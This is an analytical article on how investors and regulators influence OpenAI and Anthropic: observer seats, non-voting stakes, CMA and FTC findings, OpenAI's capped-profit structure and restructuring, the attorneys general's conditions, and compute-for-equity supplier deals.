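Microsoft obtained the right to an observer on the OpenAI nonprofit's board in December 2023, after Altman's return as chief executive. Bloomberg reported the next month that Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, had taken the seat. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the role was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress. According to the Financial Times, Apple had been expected to get a similar seat but would not take one, and OpenAI planned regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

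Microsoft's explanation may be true, but the observer seat had also become a legal problem. The CMA opened its investigation of the partnership on 8 December 2023, the same month Microsoft gained the observer right. The regulator considers board representation, among other things, when it decides how much influence an investor has, so even a non-voting seat strengthened the case against Microsoft.

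Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law of 1914, forbids the same person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. Microsoft was developing its own AI models and selling products that competed with OpenAI's, and it listed OpenAI as a competitor in its July 2024 annual report. Section 8 does not mention observers, but in January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department argued in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the ban could extend to them. Even if courts disagree, an observer who passes a competitor's plans to their employer may help the two companies coordinate, which other competition laws forbid.

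Foreign investors have a further reason to avoid observer seats. CFIUS, a US government committee, reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. The NVCA warns in its notes that an observer seat can bring an investment under the committee's jurisdiction even if the investor has no control over the company. So can access to sensitive technical information or involvement in decisions about releasing certain critical technologies. Anthropic's backers include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. One of these funds might face a security review if it asked for a say over the release of models that the rules treat as critical technology.

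### Large stakes without votes

Amazon and Google made some of the largest investments in Anthropic but accepted even less formal power. Google bought non-voting shares and notes that could convert only into non-voting shares. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted a New York Times account of court filings showing that Google, which then owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15% and had no votes, board seat or board observer.

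Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, valued Amazon's investment in Anthropic at about $74 billion in the spring of 2026, with $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock and $42.2 billion in convertible notes. The notes carry no votes and do not count as shares until they convert, so Amazon's ownership percentage understated how much it stood to gain from Anthropic's success.

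A ceiling on ownership limits how much an investor can put in, even when the company wants the money. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $30 billion of it subject to conditions. Suppose Google owned 14% of Anthropic and invested the full $40 billion at that June's valuation of $965 billion, while nobody else invested. Its stake would rise to about 17%. To keep Google at 15%, other investors would have to put in roughly $160 billion at the same time.

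Anthropic raised large sums from others, and the conditions spread out Google's payments. At the listing, Amazon and Google together owned 28% of the company. Amazon held 14.6%, which leaves about 13% for Google, below the reported ceiling.

Amazon's ownership cap is less clear. Rijo reported from the October exhibits that Amazon capped its stake at 12%, but the final prospectus listed its stake as 14.6%. Both figures could be correct if the cap only stops Amazon from converting notes when it already owns more than 12%, or if the cap counts shares differently from the prospectus. Either explanation would fit the prospectus, which described a contractual cap that restricted Amazon's conversions.

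Both sides had reasons to agree to these limits. Anthropic could take tens of billions of dollars from companies that also develop AI models without giving them a vote on its directors. Amazon and Google faced less scrutiny from regulators. US law requires investors to notify the government before buying voting shares above a certain value, but exempts non-voting shares. In Britain, the CMA's guidance has long treated a voting stake of 15% or more as large enough to examine for influence. Google's ceiling is also 15%, though this may be a coincidence.

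An investor with a non-voting stake still has influence over a company that depends on it for things such as money, chips or customers. Competition regulators have examined such dependence more closely than anyone else outside the companies.

### What the British regulator found about influence

The CMA can review a partnership as a merger only if the partnership has brought two businesses under common ownership or control and the companies' sales or market share in Britain is large enough. British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, which lets an investor affect a company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, which lets an investor determine that policy without owning a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means owning a majority. A rise from one level to the next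 can count as a new merger.

The regulator looks at votes, board seats, and other ties such as supply contracts and loans. It also asks how the relationship works in practice, and in these cases it read the companies' internal documents. It removed many passages from its published decisions at the companies' request, so outsiders can often see a conclusion without the facts behind it.

The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board rights, and Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, none of the trustees had ever worked at Google. But a side letter gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right could bring influence, but thought it unlikely here because other investors had the same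 or similar rights and might want different things.

Evidence of the companies' conduct supported this view. The regulator found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in setting its commercial policy. Staff at the two companies were often in contact, but mostly about technical matters. Anthropic used Amazon as its main cloud provider, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. None of its agreements with Google for computing, distribution or funding required it to get Google's consent to a course of action.

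The argument about other investors is weaker than the evidence from the documents. Investors with the same rights offset one another only when they disagree. Amazon and Google compete in cloud computing, so they might disagree about where Anthropic should buy its chips. But both sell access to Claude through their own cloud platforms, so both could object if Anthropic wanted to delay a profitable model.

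The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion by March 2024 through notes convertible into non-voting stock, and it had consultation rights like Google's. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA ended its inquiry because Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million and it found no market in which the two companies together supplied 25% or more. Rijo reported that Anthropic's worldwide revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so its British sales would probably be large enough for a new inquiry.

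Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the CMA had run out of time to review that. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024, OpenAI made a further submission about Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs", whose names the CMA removed from the published text.

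The CMA found that Microsoft had few formal governance rights over OpenAI. Its vetoes mostly covered the usual financial protections for investors, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled strategy and management. Yet Microsoft had regular contact with senior managers and had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence. It was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power for several years, held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and benefited from contractual limits on how OpenAI could sell its models.

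Even an ordinary financial protection may have given Microsoft influence over other matters. OpenAI told the CMA in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights to gain more influence while OpenAI was planning to restructure. The published decision does not name the right, but the CMA classed it as a type of financial investor protection. The CMA considered the way Microsoft may have used it consistent with a high degree of influence.

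Microsoft's power over OpenAI had limits. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. It also agreed with Apple to put ChatGPT on Apple devices. In January 2025 Microsoft loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which left OpenAI freer to buy from others. The CMA also pointed to the end of Microsoft's observer right and to the nonprofit board's growth from four members to ten. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy.

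| Partnership | Date of decision | Investor's rights and ties | Conclusion on influence | Why the CMA could not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Notes convertible into non-voting stock; consultation rights; main cloud supplier | None reached | Sales and market share too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Non-voting stock and notes; consultation rights; one of several suppliers | No material influence | No common control |
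| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Financial vetoes; observer until July 2024; exclusive supply and licensing | High material influence, but no control | No rise in the level of control |

In its Microsoft decision, the CMA relied particularly on recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The companies had announced some of these changes only six weeks earlier, so the CMA might have reached the opposite conclusion in the summer of 2024. It was examining influence over commercial policy, so its findings offer little direct evidence about whether Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI told the regulator early in the inquiry that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products.

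### Information and consultation

Google and Anthropic first signed a side letter in October 2022, but the CMA did not learn what rights it contained until 18 months later, in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's investment. The latest known version of the letter was signed in August 2024. In its published decision, the CMA disclosed only one of the letter's rights, the right to consult and advise management. Amazon had a similar right, as well as a right to raise concerns about significant business issues.

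The wording closely resembles a standard document called a management rights letter. Venture funds that invest pension money ask for one because American pension rules treat a fund more favourably if it has contractual rights to take part in managing its companies. The standard letter also lets an investor without a board seat inspect the company's books, receive board papers and speak to the board. Its widespread use may explain why several of Anthropic's investors had similar rights, and suggests that those rights were fairly ordinary, although the hidden terms may have gone further. A consultation right requires managers to listen to an investor's advice but not to follow it.

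Most large investors get their regular information through the investors' rights agreement. Under the NVCA's model, investors above a negotiated size receive:

- annual accounts within 180 days of the end of the year
- quarterly accounts within 45 days, with a count of all shares and options
- monthly accounts within 30 days, if the parties agree to this
- the budget that the board has approved for the year.

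Investors above the threshold may also visit the company's premises, examine its books and question its officers. Smaller investors can ask for a count of the shares once a quarter, and the model contract waives all investors' right under Delaware law to inspect the company's records. An investor below the threshold may therefore know little about the company beyond what is public.

These terms don't cover safety tests, security breaches or what a new AI model can do. An investor could ask an officer about these during a visit, but the company may refuse to reveal anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential. Investors who want regular reports on dangerous capabilities would have to negotiate for them separately, perhaps in a side letter. The model agreement also requires investors to use confidential information only to monitor their investment, so they could not freely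 warn the public about what they learn.

Strategic investors can learn far more through their commercial contracts. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the cloud companies gained access to some combination of their partners' finances, customer usage, revenue, development methods and technology. In some cases the partners could place engineers in each other's companies. FTC staff warned that the cloud companies might use what they learned to build competing products.

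The staff also found that the contracts gave cloud companies consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees", and that some allowed influence through board seats. The staff combined or anonymised many details to protect business secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company had which right. The mention of board seats may refer to Microsoft's unused right to appoint a director. The staff described the partnerships but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

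### Most-favoured terms and later rounds

An early investor that worries a later one will get a better side letter can ask for a most-favoured-investor clause, which obliges the company to offer that investor any better terms it gives to others. For example, if one fund has such a clause and a second fund then obtains monthly accounts, the company has to tell the first fund, which can choose to receive them as well.

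Companies usually limit these clauses. An investor may be able to claim only the terms given to investors that put in the same amount or less, or the clause may exclude terms given to strategic investors. A fund that invests $500 million could not then claim the rights of a cloud company that invests $10 billion. The similar consultation rights of Anthropic's investors could have come from such a clause, but a standard letter would explain them equally well.

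Investors also ask for the option to join later rounds so that new share sales do not shrink their stakes. Under the NVCA's model, the company tells its major investors the price and terms of a planned sale, and they have 20 days to decide. Each may buy enough new shares to keep its percentage of the company. If some decline, the others get 10 more days to buy the unsold shares. The company can then sell the rest to outsiders, but not on better terms than it offered the major investors.

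The option is expensive to use when a company raises as much as OpenAI has. An investor with 2% of OpenAI before its $122 billion round would have had to pay $2.4 billion to keep that percentage. If it had bought nothing, its stake would have fallen to about 1.7%. Under an optional clause in the NVCA's model, an investor that does not buy its full share also loses the option for all later rounds.

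According to the NVCA's notes, companies often negotiate who gets the new shares, and investors waive the formal option. The option still gives investors bargaining power. Contracts usually let holders of a set percentage of the preferred stock waive such rights for everyone, so an investor that fears being outvoted may ask for a side letter containing its own promise that the other investors cannot waive.

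### Exclusivity and promises that bind investors

An exclusivity clause can restrict a company's choices more than a board seat would, because a director can only vote against a partnership with a rival, while the clause can rule it out. According to the CMA, OpenAI approached Microsoft in early 2023 about working with another software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company instead built its product using OpenAI's publicly available service. The published account does not establish that Microsoft blocked the deal, but OpenAI did raise the proposal with an investor that had no seat on its board.

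Anthropic avoided this kind of dependence on a single partner. Its agreements with Amazon and Google for computing power and model sales were not exclusive, according to the CMA, including its decision on Google. If one partner made unwelcome demands, Anthropic could threaten to move more of its business to the other. However, the FTC's staff pointed out that spending commitments and the technical work of moving to different chips can make switching hard even without an exclusive contract.

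A company that many investors want to fund can also impose restrictions on them, though the usual terms leave investors free to back competitors. In the NVCA's model terms, the company acknowledges that venture funds look at many businesses and agrees not to sue a fund merely for investing in a rival. A financial firm counts as a competitor under these terms only if it owns at least 20% of a rival company or can choose one of that company's directors.

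Reuters reported that OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion round in October 2024 not to fund five rivals: Anthropic, xAI, the research company Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity and the business software company Glean. Investors were competing for a place in the round, so OpenAI could make the request without offering much in return.

The request does not seem to have been a binding ban. In Musk's lawsuit, Altman stated under oath that OpenAI had not generally prohibited investors from backing its rivals. He said investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors.

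Several of OpenAI's backers later invested in Anthropic, one of the companies on the list. Nvidia, which took part in the October 2024 round, committed $10 billion in late 2025, and Microsoft committed $5 billion, Nolan reported. The venture firm Sequoia, another OpenAI investor, also bought a stake. It is not publicly known whether any of them gave up access to information about OpenAI in order to invest.

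## OpenAI's capped returns and how they were removed

In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked investors not to back its rivals. The investors also made a demand: The New York Times reported that OpenAI had to become a for-profit business within two years, or the $6.6 billion it had just raised would become debt. The change could end a 2019 rule that limited how much OpenAI could ever pay its investors.

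### A ceiling on what investors could receive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its directors soon decided that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. In 2019 they set up a company that could take investors' money but stayed under the nonprofit board's control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive up to a set multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For a single investor, the rule was:

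payout = min(share of distributions, cap multiple × sum invested)

Distributions are the money the company pays out to its owners, and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. An investor that put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times its investment could receive at most $1 billion. If its share of distributions came to $400 million, it would keep the full amount. If its share came to $3 billion, it would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

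The cap of 100 times their investment applied to first-round investors, who included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower, since later investors took less risk. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investors.

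The 2019 rules also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote on payouts. Investors signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes in full a notice that advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

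These rules were more vulnerable than the vetoes in an ordinary charter, which investors will defend because the vetoes protect them. The cap protected the nonprofit's claim to the surplus, and through it the public, at the expense of the investors and employees whom the company most needed to please. OpenAI had also said in 2019 that it might change the arrangement as circumstances changed.

### What a cap does to the appetite for risk

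A cap on returns can make investors more cautious. For example, an investor that has put in 1 could push the company towards either of two plans. The cautious plan is certain to bring in 60. The gamble has a 10% chance of bringing in 1,000 and otherwise brings in nothing, so its expected value, the average result over many tries, is 100.

| Who receives the money | Cautious plan | Gamble (expected value) |
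|---|---:|---:|
| Investor, no cap | 60 | 100 |
| Investor, capped at 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Nonprofit, when the investor is capped at 100 | 0 | 90 |

Suppose an investor can choose between a certain return of 60 and a 10% chance of 1,000. Without a cap, the gamble is worth 100 on average, so the investor prefers it. If returns are capped at 100, the gamble is worth only 10 on average, so the investor prefers the certain 60.

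In the last row, however, the nonprofit collects the 900 above the cap if the gamble succeeds, which gives it a stronger financial reason to gamble than an uncapped investor would have. The cap therefore shifts the incentive to gamble from the investors to the nonprofit. Whether that makes the company safer depends on the nonprofit's directors, who at OpenAI had a duty to the mission and mostly had no money at stake.

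A cap also has no effect when it is far above any likely return. If the prize in the gamble were 90, a cap of 100 would not change the investor's choice. An investor that bought in at a $20 billion valuation with a cap of 100 times its investment would not reach the cap until OpenAI was worth $2 trillion, or more if the company issued new shares. A cap does not change how much the investor can lose, either. An investor in a limited company can lose only what it put in, however much harm a failed gamble does to other people.

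The Economist reported in 2023 that, after a rule change, OpenAI's caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten increases, a cap of 100 would have become 619. The gamble would then have been worth about 62 to the capped investor, slightly more than the certain 60, so the cap would no longer have deterred the investor from taking it.

### Microsoft's place in the queue

The cap limited how much an investor could receive, and separate terms set the order of payment. Fortune reported in January 2023, based on documents it had seen, that the first-round investors would recover their capital before anyone else. Microsoft would then take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and 49% after that until it had received $92 billion, when its share would pass to the nonprofit. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* gives a similar order, with the earliest investors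 and employees ahead of Microsoft and the nonprofit last. OpenAI has never published the contracts, so these accounts are the best available.

A limit of $92 billion is about seven times $13 billion, which fits Altman's remark about single digits. If the $92 billion included the recovered investment, Microsoft would have reached its limit after OpenAI had distributed roughly $180 billion of profit, with Microsoft taking 75% of the first $17 billion and 49% of the next $161 billion. OpenAI was losing money, so Microsoft was far from reaching the limit. But a stake's value depends on what its owner can expect to receive in future, and by late 2025 OpenAI's valuation had risen so far that Microsoft's stake would have been worth more than $92 billion without the cap.

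### Conditions attached to the money

Converting the October 2024 investment into debt would have hurt OpenAI, because it would have had to repay the money and lenders are paid before shareholders. If OpenAI kept growing, the conversion would also have hurt the investors, because lenders don't share in a company's growth. The condition was therefore most threatening if OpenAI ran into trouble, when $6.6 billion would have been hardest to repay.

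In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to lift the cap and also end the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would keep a large stake and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Press reports in January 2025 put the value of its proposed stake at about $30 billion.

SoftBank added to the pressure on OpenAI to restructure in March 2025. It agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Fried and Reiter conclude that this condition was at least part of the reason OpenAI changed its legal form. In October, The Information reported that SoftBank had approved the last $22.5 billion of its share, again on condition that the restructuring went through. SoftBank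 paid in December. This commitment was separate from the $30 billion that SoftBank promised OpenAI in 2026.

OpenAI originally planned to end both the nonprofit's control and the cap on investors' returns. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the cap would still be removed. SoftBank went ahead with its investment, which suggests that it cared more about the limit on its profits than about who appointed the directors.

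Because OpenAI needed their money, SoftBank and the 2024 investors gave it a reason to change its structure by a deadline, whereas a veto could only have blocked a change.

Microsoft, by contrast, could refuse. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* describes it as another party, besides the regulators, with the power to block the restructuring. The source of that power is not public, but it may be the unnamed financial protection that OpenAI had raised with the CMA. Microsoft's consent became more valuable as the new investors' deadlines approached.

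### What Microsoft and OpenAI exchanged

Much of the bargaining concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's founding principles define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's earlier licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. The board could therefore have denied Microsoft access to OpenAI's most valuable technology by declaring that the company had reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, which OpenAI would meet only once it had developed systems that could earn its early investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion.

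The companies signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025, the day the restructuring closed, and amended it six months later.

| Subject | Earlier terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return on its stake | Capped, reportedly at $92 billion | Uncapped stake of about 27% | No change announced |
| Licence to models and products | Excluded AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
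| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | No change announced |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever the technology does, with a total cap |
| Selling OpenAI's models through rival clouds | Restricted | Software-interface (API) products only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Allowed for all products |

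OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, or ten times the $13 billion Microsoft had promised. It put Microsoft's previous stake at 32.5%, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. Fried and Reiter, like many press reports, put that earlier stake at 49%, which is also the share of profits Microsoft was reportedly due once it had recovered its money. The 32.5% and 49% figures probably measure different things.

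In return for its consent, Microsoft also became free to develop AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the companies capped the computing power it could use for the resulting models, at a level far above what developers were then using to train leading models. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first.

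OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies, sell its models to American national security agencies through any cloud, and release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft gave up its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware and its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

If OpenAI's board had kept the sole right to declare AGI, it could have ended Microsoft's revenue share whenever the payments became a burden. The panel protected Microsoft from this, but the announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply. The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, criticised the loss of OpenAI's option not to sell AGI at all. OpenAI had that option because Microsoft's old licence stopped at AGI. Microsoft's rights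 now continue past that point "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the announcement did not define.

The panel lost much of its importance within six months. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, the revenue share no longer depends on OpenAI's technological progress, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The panel's verdict may still determine when Microsoft loses access to research methods, which the April announcement did not mention. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share that OpenAI pays at 20% of revenue. Particle News, an aggregator and therefore a weak source, reports a new $38 billion cap on total payments. If both figures are right, the payments will stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion in qualifying revenue, even if that happens before 2030.

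One kind of payment from OpenAI to Microsoft is again capped, this time by a commercial contract. Money above the cap stays with OpenAI's shareholders, including Microsoft, instead of going to the nonprofit.

The 2019 cap never covered what Microsoft earned by doing business with OpenAI. Lu (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (Yicai), reported from Microsoft's filings that it took in $24.1 billion under its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. By then, Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised to invest. OpenAI brought it another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Microsoft has to pay for data centres and chips out of this revenue, but earning so much from OpenAI as a customer still gives it a reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, whether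 or not the returns on its shares are capped.

### The attorneys general's terms

A nonprofit has no shareholders who can sue its directors for mistreating them, so in Delaware the attorney general represents the people it is supposed to benefit. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general also had authority, because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there. Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the funding round that depended on a restructuring.

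Both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that they negotiated with OpenAI. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds its power over the board of the operating company, OpenAI Group, through a special class of shares, Class N. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum that also lists what OpenAI Group cannot do without the Foundation's written approval:

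- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions
- change its charter or bylaws in ways that single out the Class N shares for harm.

The list works like an investor's protective provisions, except that a charity holds the rights. The fourth item matters most to outside investors because it prevents OpenAI from offering them a real vote on the board in exchange for money unless the Foundation agrees.

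The charter requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the risk is within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

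The scope of "safety and security" is uncertain. The full description of the committee's authority is in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise safety questions, which could give the committee a say over a wide range of decisions. Not For Private Gain notes that profit and the mission may also conflict in decisions the rule does not clearly cover, such as lobbying.

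The attorneys general gave themselves a continuing role. The Foundation's board members must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its Class N rights, and must pay for any experts the state hires to study the proposal. The state would still have to go to court to stop the deal, so the notice requirement is weaker than a veto. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

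### What votes investors now hold

Outside shareholders gained one power over the board. Fried and Reiter, who read the new charter, report that shareholders with two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI Group began with seven directors, so these shareholders could remove two a year.

Microsoft was initially well placed to block such a vote. If each share carried one vote, the Foundation held 26% of the votes and Microsoft held 27%. Microsoft therefore had about 36% of the votes outside the Foundation, which left all other holders with less than two-thirds. Microsoft may have lost this position in the spring of 2026. If it bought nothing in the $122 billion round and all existing stakes shrank in proportion, its percentage of the votes outside the Foundation fell to about 30%.

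The power to remove directors is of limited use even to investors who can assemble the votes, because the Foundation can fill the empty seat with anyone it likes. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite". Not For Private Gain takes it more seriously, since investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. That possibility might make directors more careful about offending investors. But removing a director would take a very large and public vote, and the Foundation could appoint a like-minded replacement the next day, so investors would probably try it only in a serious crisis.

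OpenAI Group can now dismiss its chief executive only with the votes of two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, 2026). Before, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. With five non-employee directors, the rule raises the number of votes needed from three to four, but with six it makes no difference because a majority is already four. The Foundation could get around the rule by replacing directors who refused to dismiss the chief executive.

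Investors may hold further vetoes in OpenAI's unpublished contracts.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Financially, the nonprofit exchanged its claim on all returns above the caps for a fixed share of the whole company. Its direct stake in the old company was about 2%, according to a 2023 report that Not For Private Gain cites. In the exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As a simplified example, suppose the old caps totaled $300 billion, and ignore the 2% stake.

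| Total OpenAI ever pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $104 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $700 billion | $260 billion |

Under these assumptions, the new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI pays out less than about $405 billion in total, and worse if it pays out more. The real caps are secret. They were due to grow, and at 20% a year they would have doubled in about four years, so the nonprofit's old claim was worth less than it would have been under fixed caps.

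The Foundation keeps part of its old claim through a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It gets them if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI says the number of shares increases the further the price exceeds the target, but has not disclosed how many. It expects the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success. It also says the nonprofit's directors took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously.

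Critics think the nonprofit gave up much more than it received. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought more than $500 billion plausible, but left the full calculation to others. At the time, investors valued all of OpenAI at about $500 billion. To have lost $250 billion while receiving $130 billion, the nonprofit must have owned claims worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company, which is possible if most of OpenAI's value lay in outcomes beyond the caps. For the higher estimate to be right, those claims must have been worth more than investors' valuation of the whole company, although that valuation did reach $852 billion within months. Not For Private Gain says, more cautiously, that nobody can judge the exchange without knowing the caps and the terms of the warrant.

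The same group worries that the warrant rewards speed. A nonprofit that gets extra shares only after a tenfold rise has a reason to approve a profitable but risky release. The old structure had a similar flaw, since the nonprofit collected everything above the caps, but that reward had no deadline.

The nonprofit gave up direct management of the business but kept the power to choose who manages it. OpenAI says the nonprofit still governs the company, as it did before. One objection is that the nonprofit and the company have nearly the same board members. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes them as largely deferring to Altman, who sits on both boards. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values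 on the business. His claim overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although the board reinstated him within days and most of its members left.

Fried and Reiter focus on the danger to investors. Their title refers to Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors fought its owner, Unilever, and greatly harmed both Unilever and their own cause. They think OpenAI's directors could do the same, because investors cannot permanently replace them.

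The two criticisms are compatible. On paper, the Foundation can overrule investors on nearly any question it can connect with safety, but it must act through directors who also run the business. The attorneys general tried to reduce this problem by requiring that a second Foundation director, besides Kolter, be off OpenAI Group's board by late October 2026. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due at about the same time, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

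## Computing power exchanged for equity and debt

In the year to June 2026, Microsoft took in about twice as much from its commercial agreements with OpenAI as it had invested in the company since 2019. Other cloud and chip companies also finance the AI developers that buy from them. Their contracts set when the developer receives the money, what it must buy and what happens if it stops paying. At Anthropic, where the suppliers' shares carry no votes, these contracts are the suppliers' main source of formal power.

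### How suppliers finance their customers

In a typical deal, a supplier buys shares in a developer, and the developer commits to buy the supplier's chips or cloud capacity for several years. The supplier invests more as the developer installs equipment or reaches revenue targets. Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer that commits to spend $40 billion on its chips. The investment covers a quarter of the bill, and the other $30 billion must come from customers, lenders and other investors. If the developer pays in full, the supplier has made $40 billion of sales and still owns its shares. If the developer fails early, the supplier loses its investment and most of the sales, and may already have built data centres to supply the developer.

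In the simplest version, the supplier pays cash for shares when the developer signs a commitment to buy computing power. The supplier then has no more money to withhold, though the developer still has to buy what it promised. A supplier that pays in tranches keeps its bargaining power for longer.

A supplier can also accept notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of rent. The developer gets equipment without spending cash upfront, but cannot use the credit for anything else. A warrant instead lets the developer buy shares in the supplier, usually for almost nothing, as its orders grow. This amounts to a discount paid in shares and gives the supplier no stake in the developer.

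### What Anthropic has to buy

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its Claude models to their own cloud customers and develop competing models. In *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, Rijo (2026) reported that Anthropic also pays cloud companies fees on nearly half of its sales. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033.

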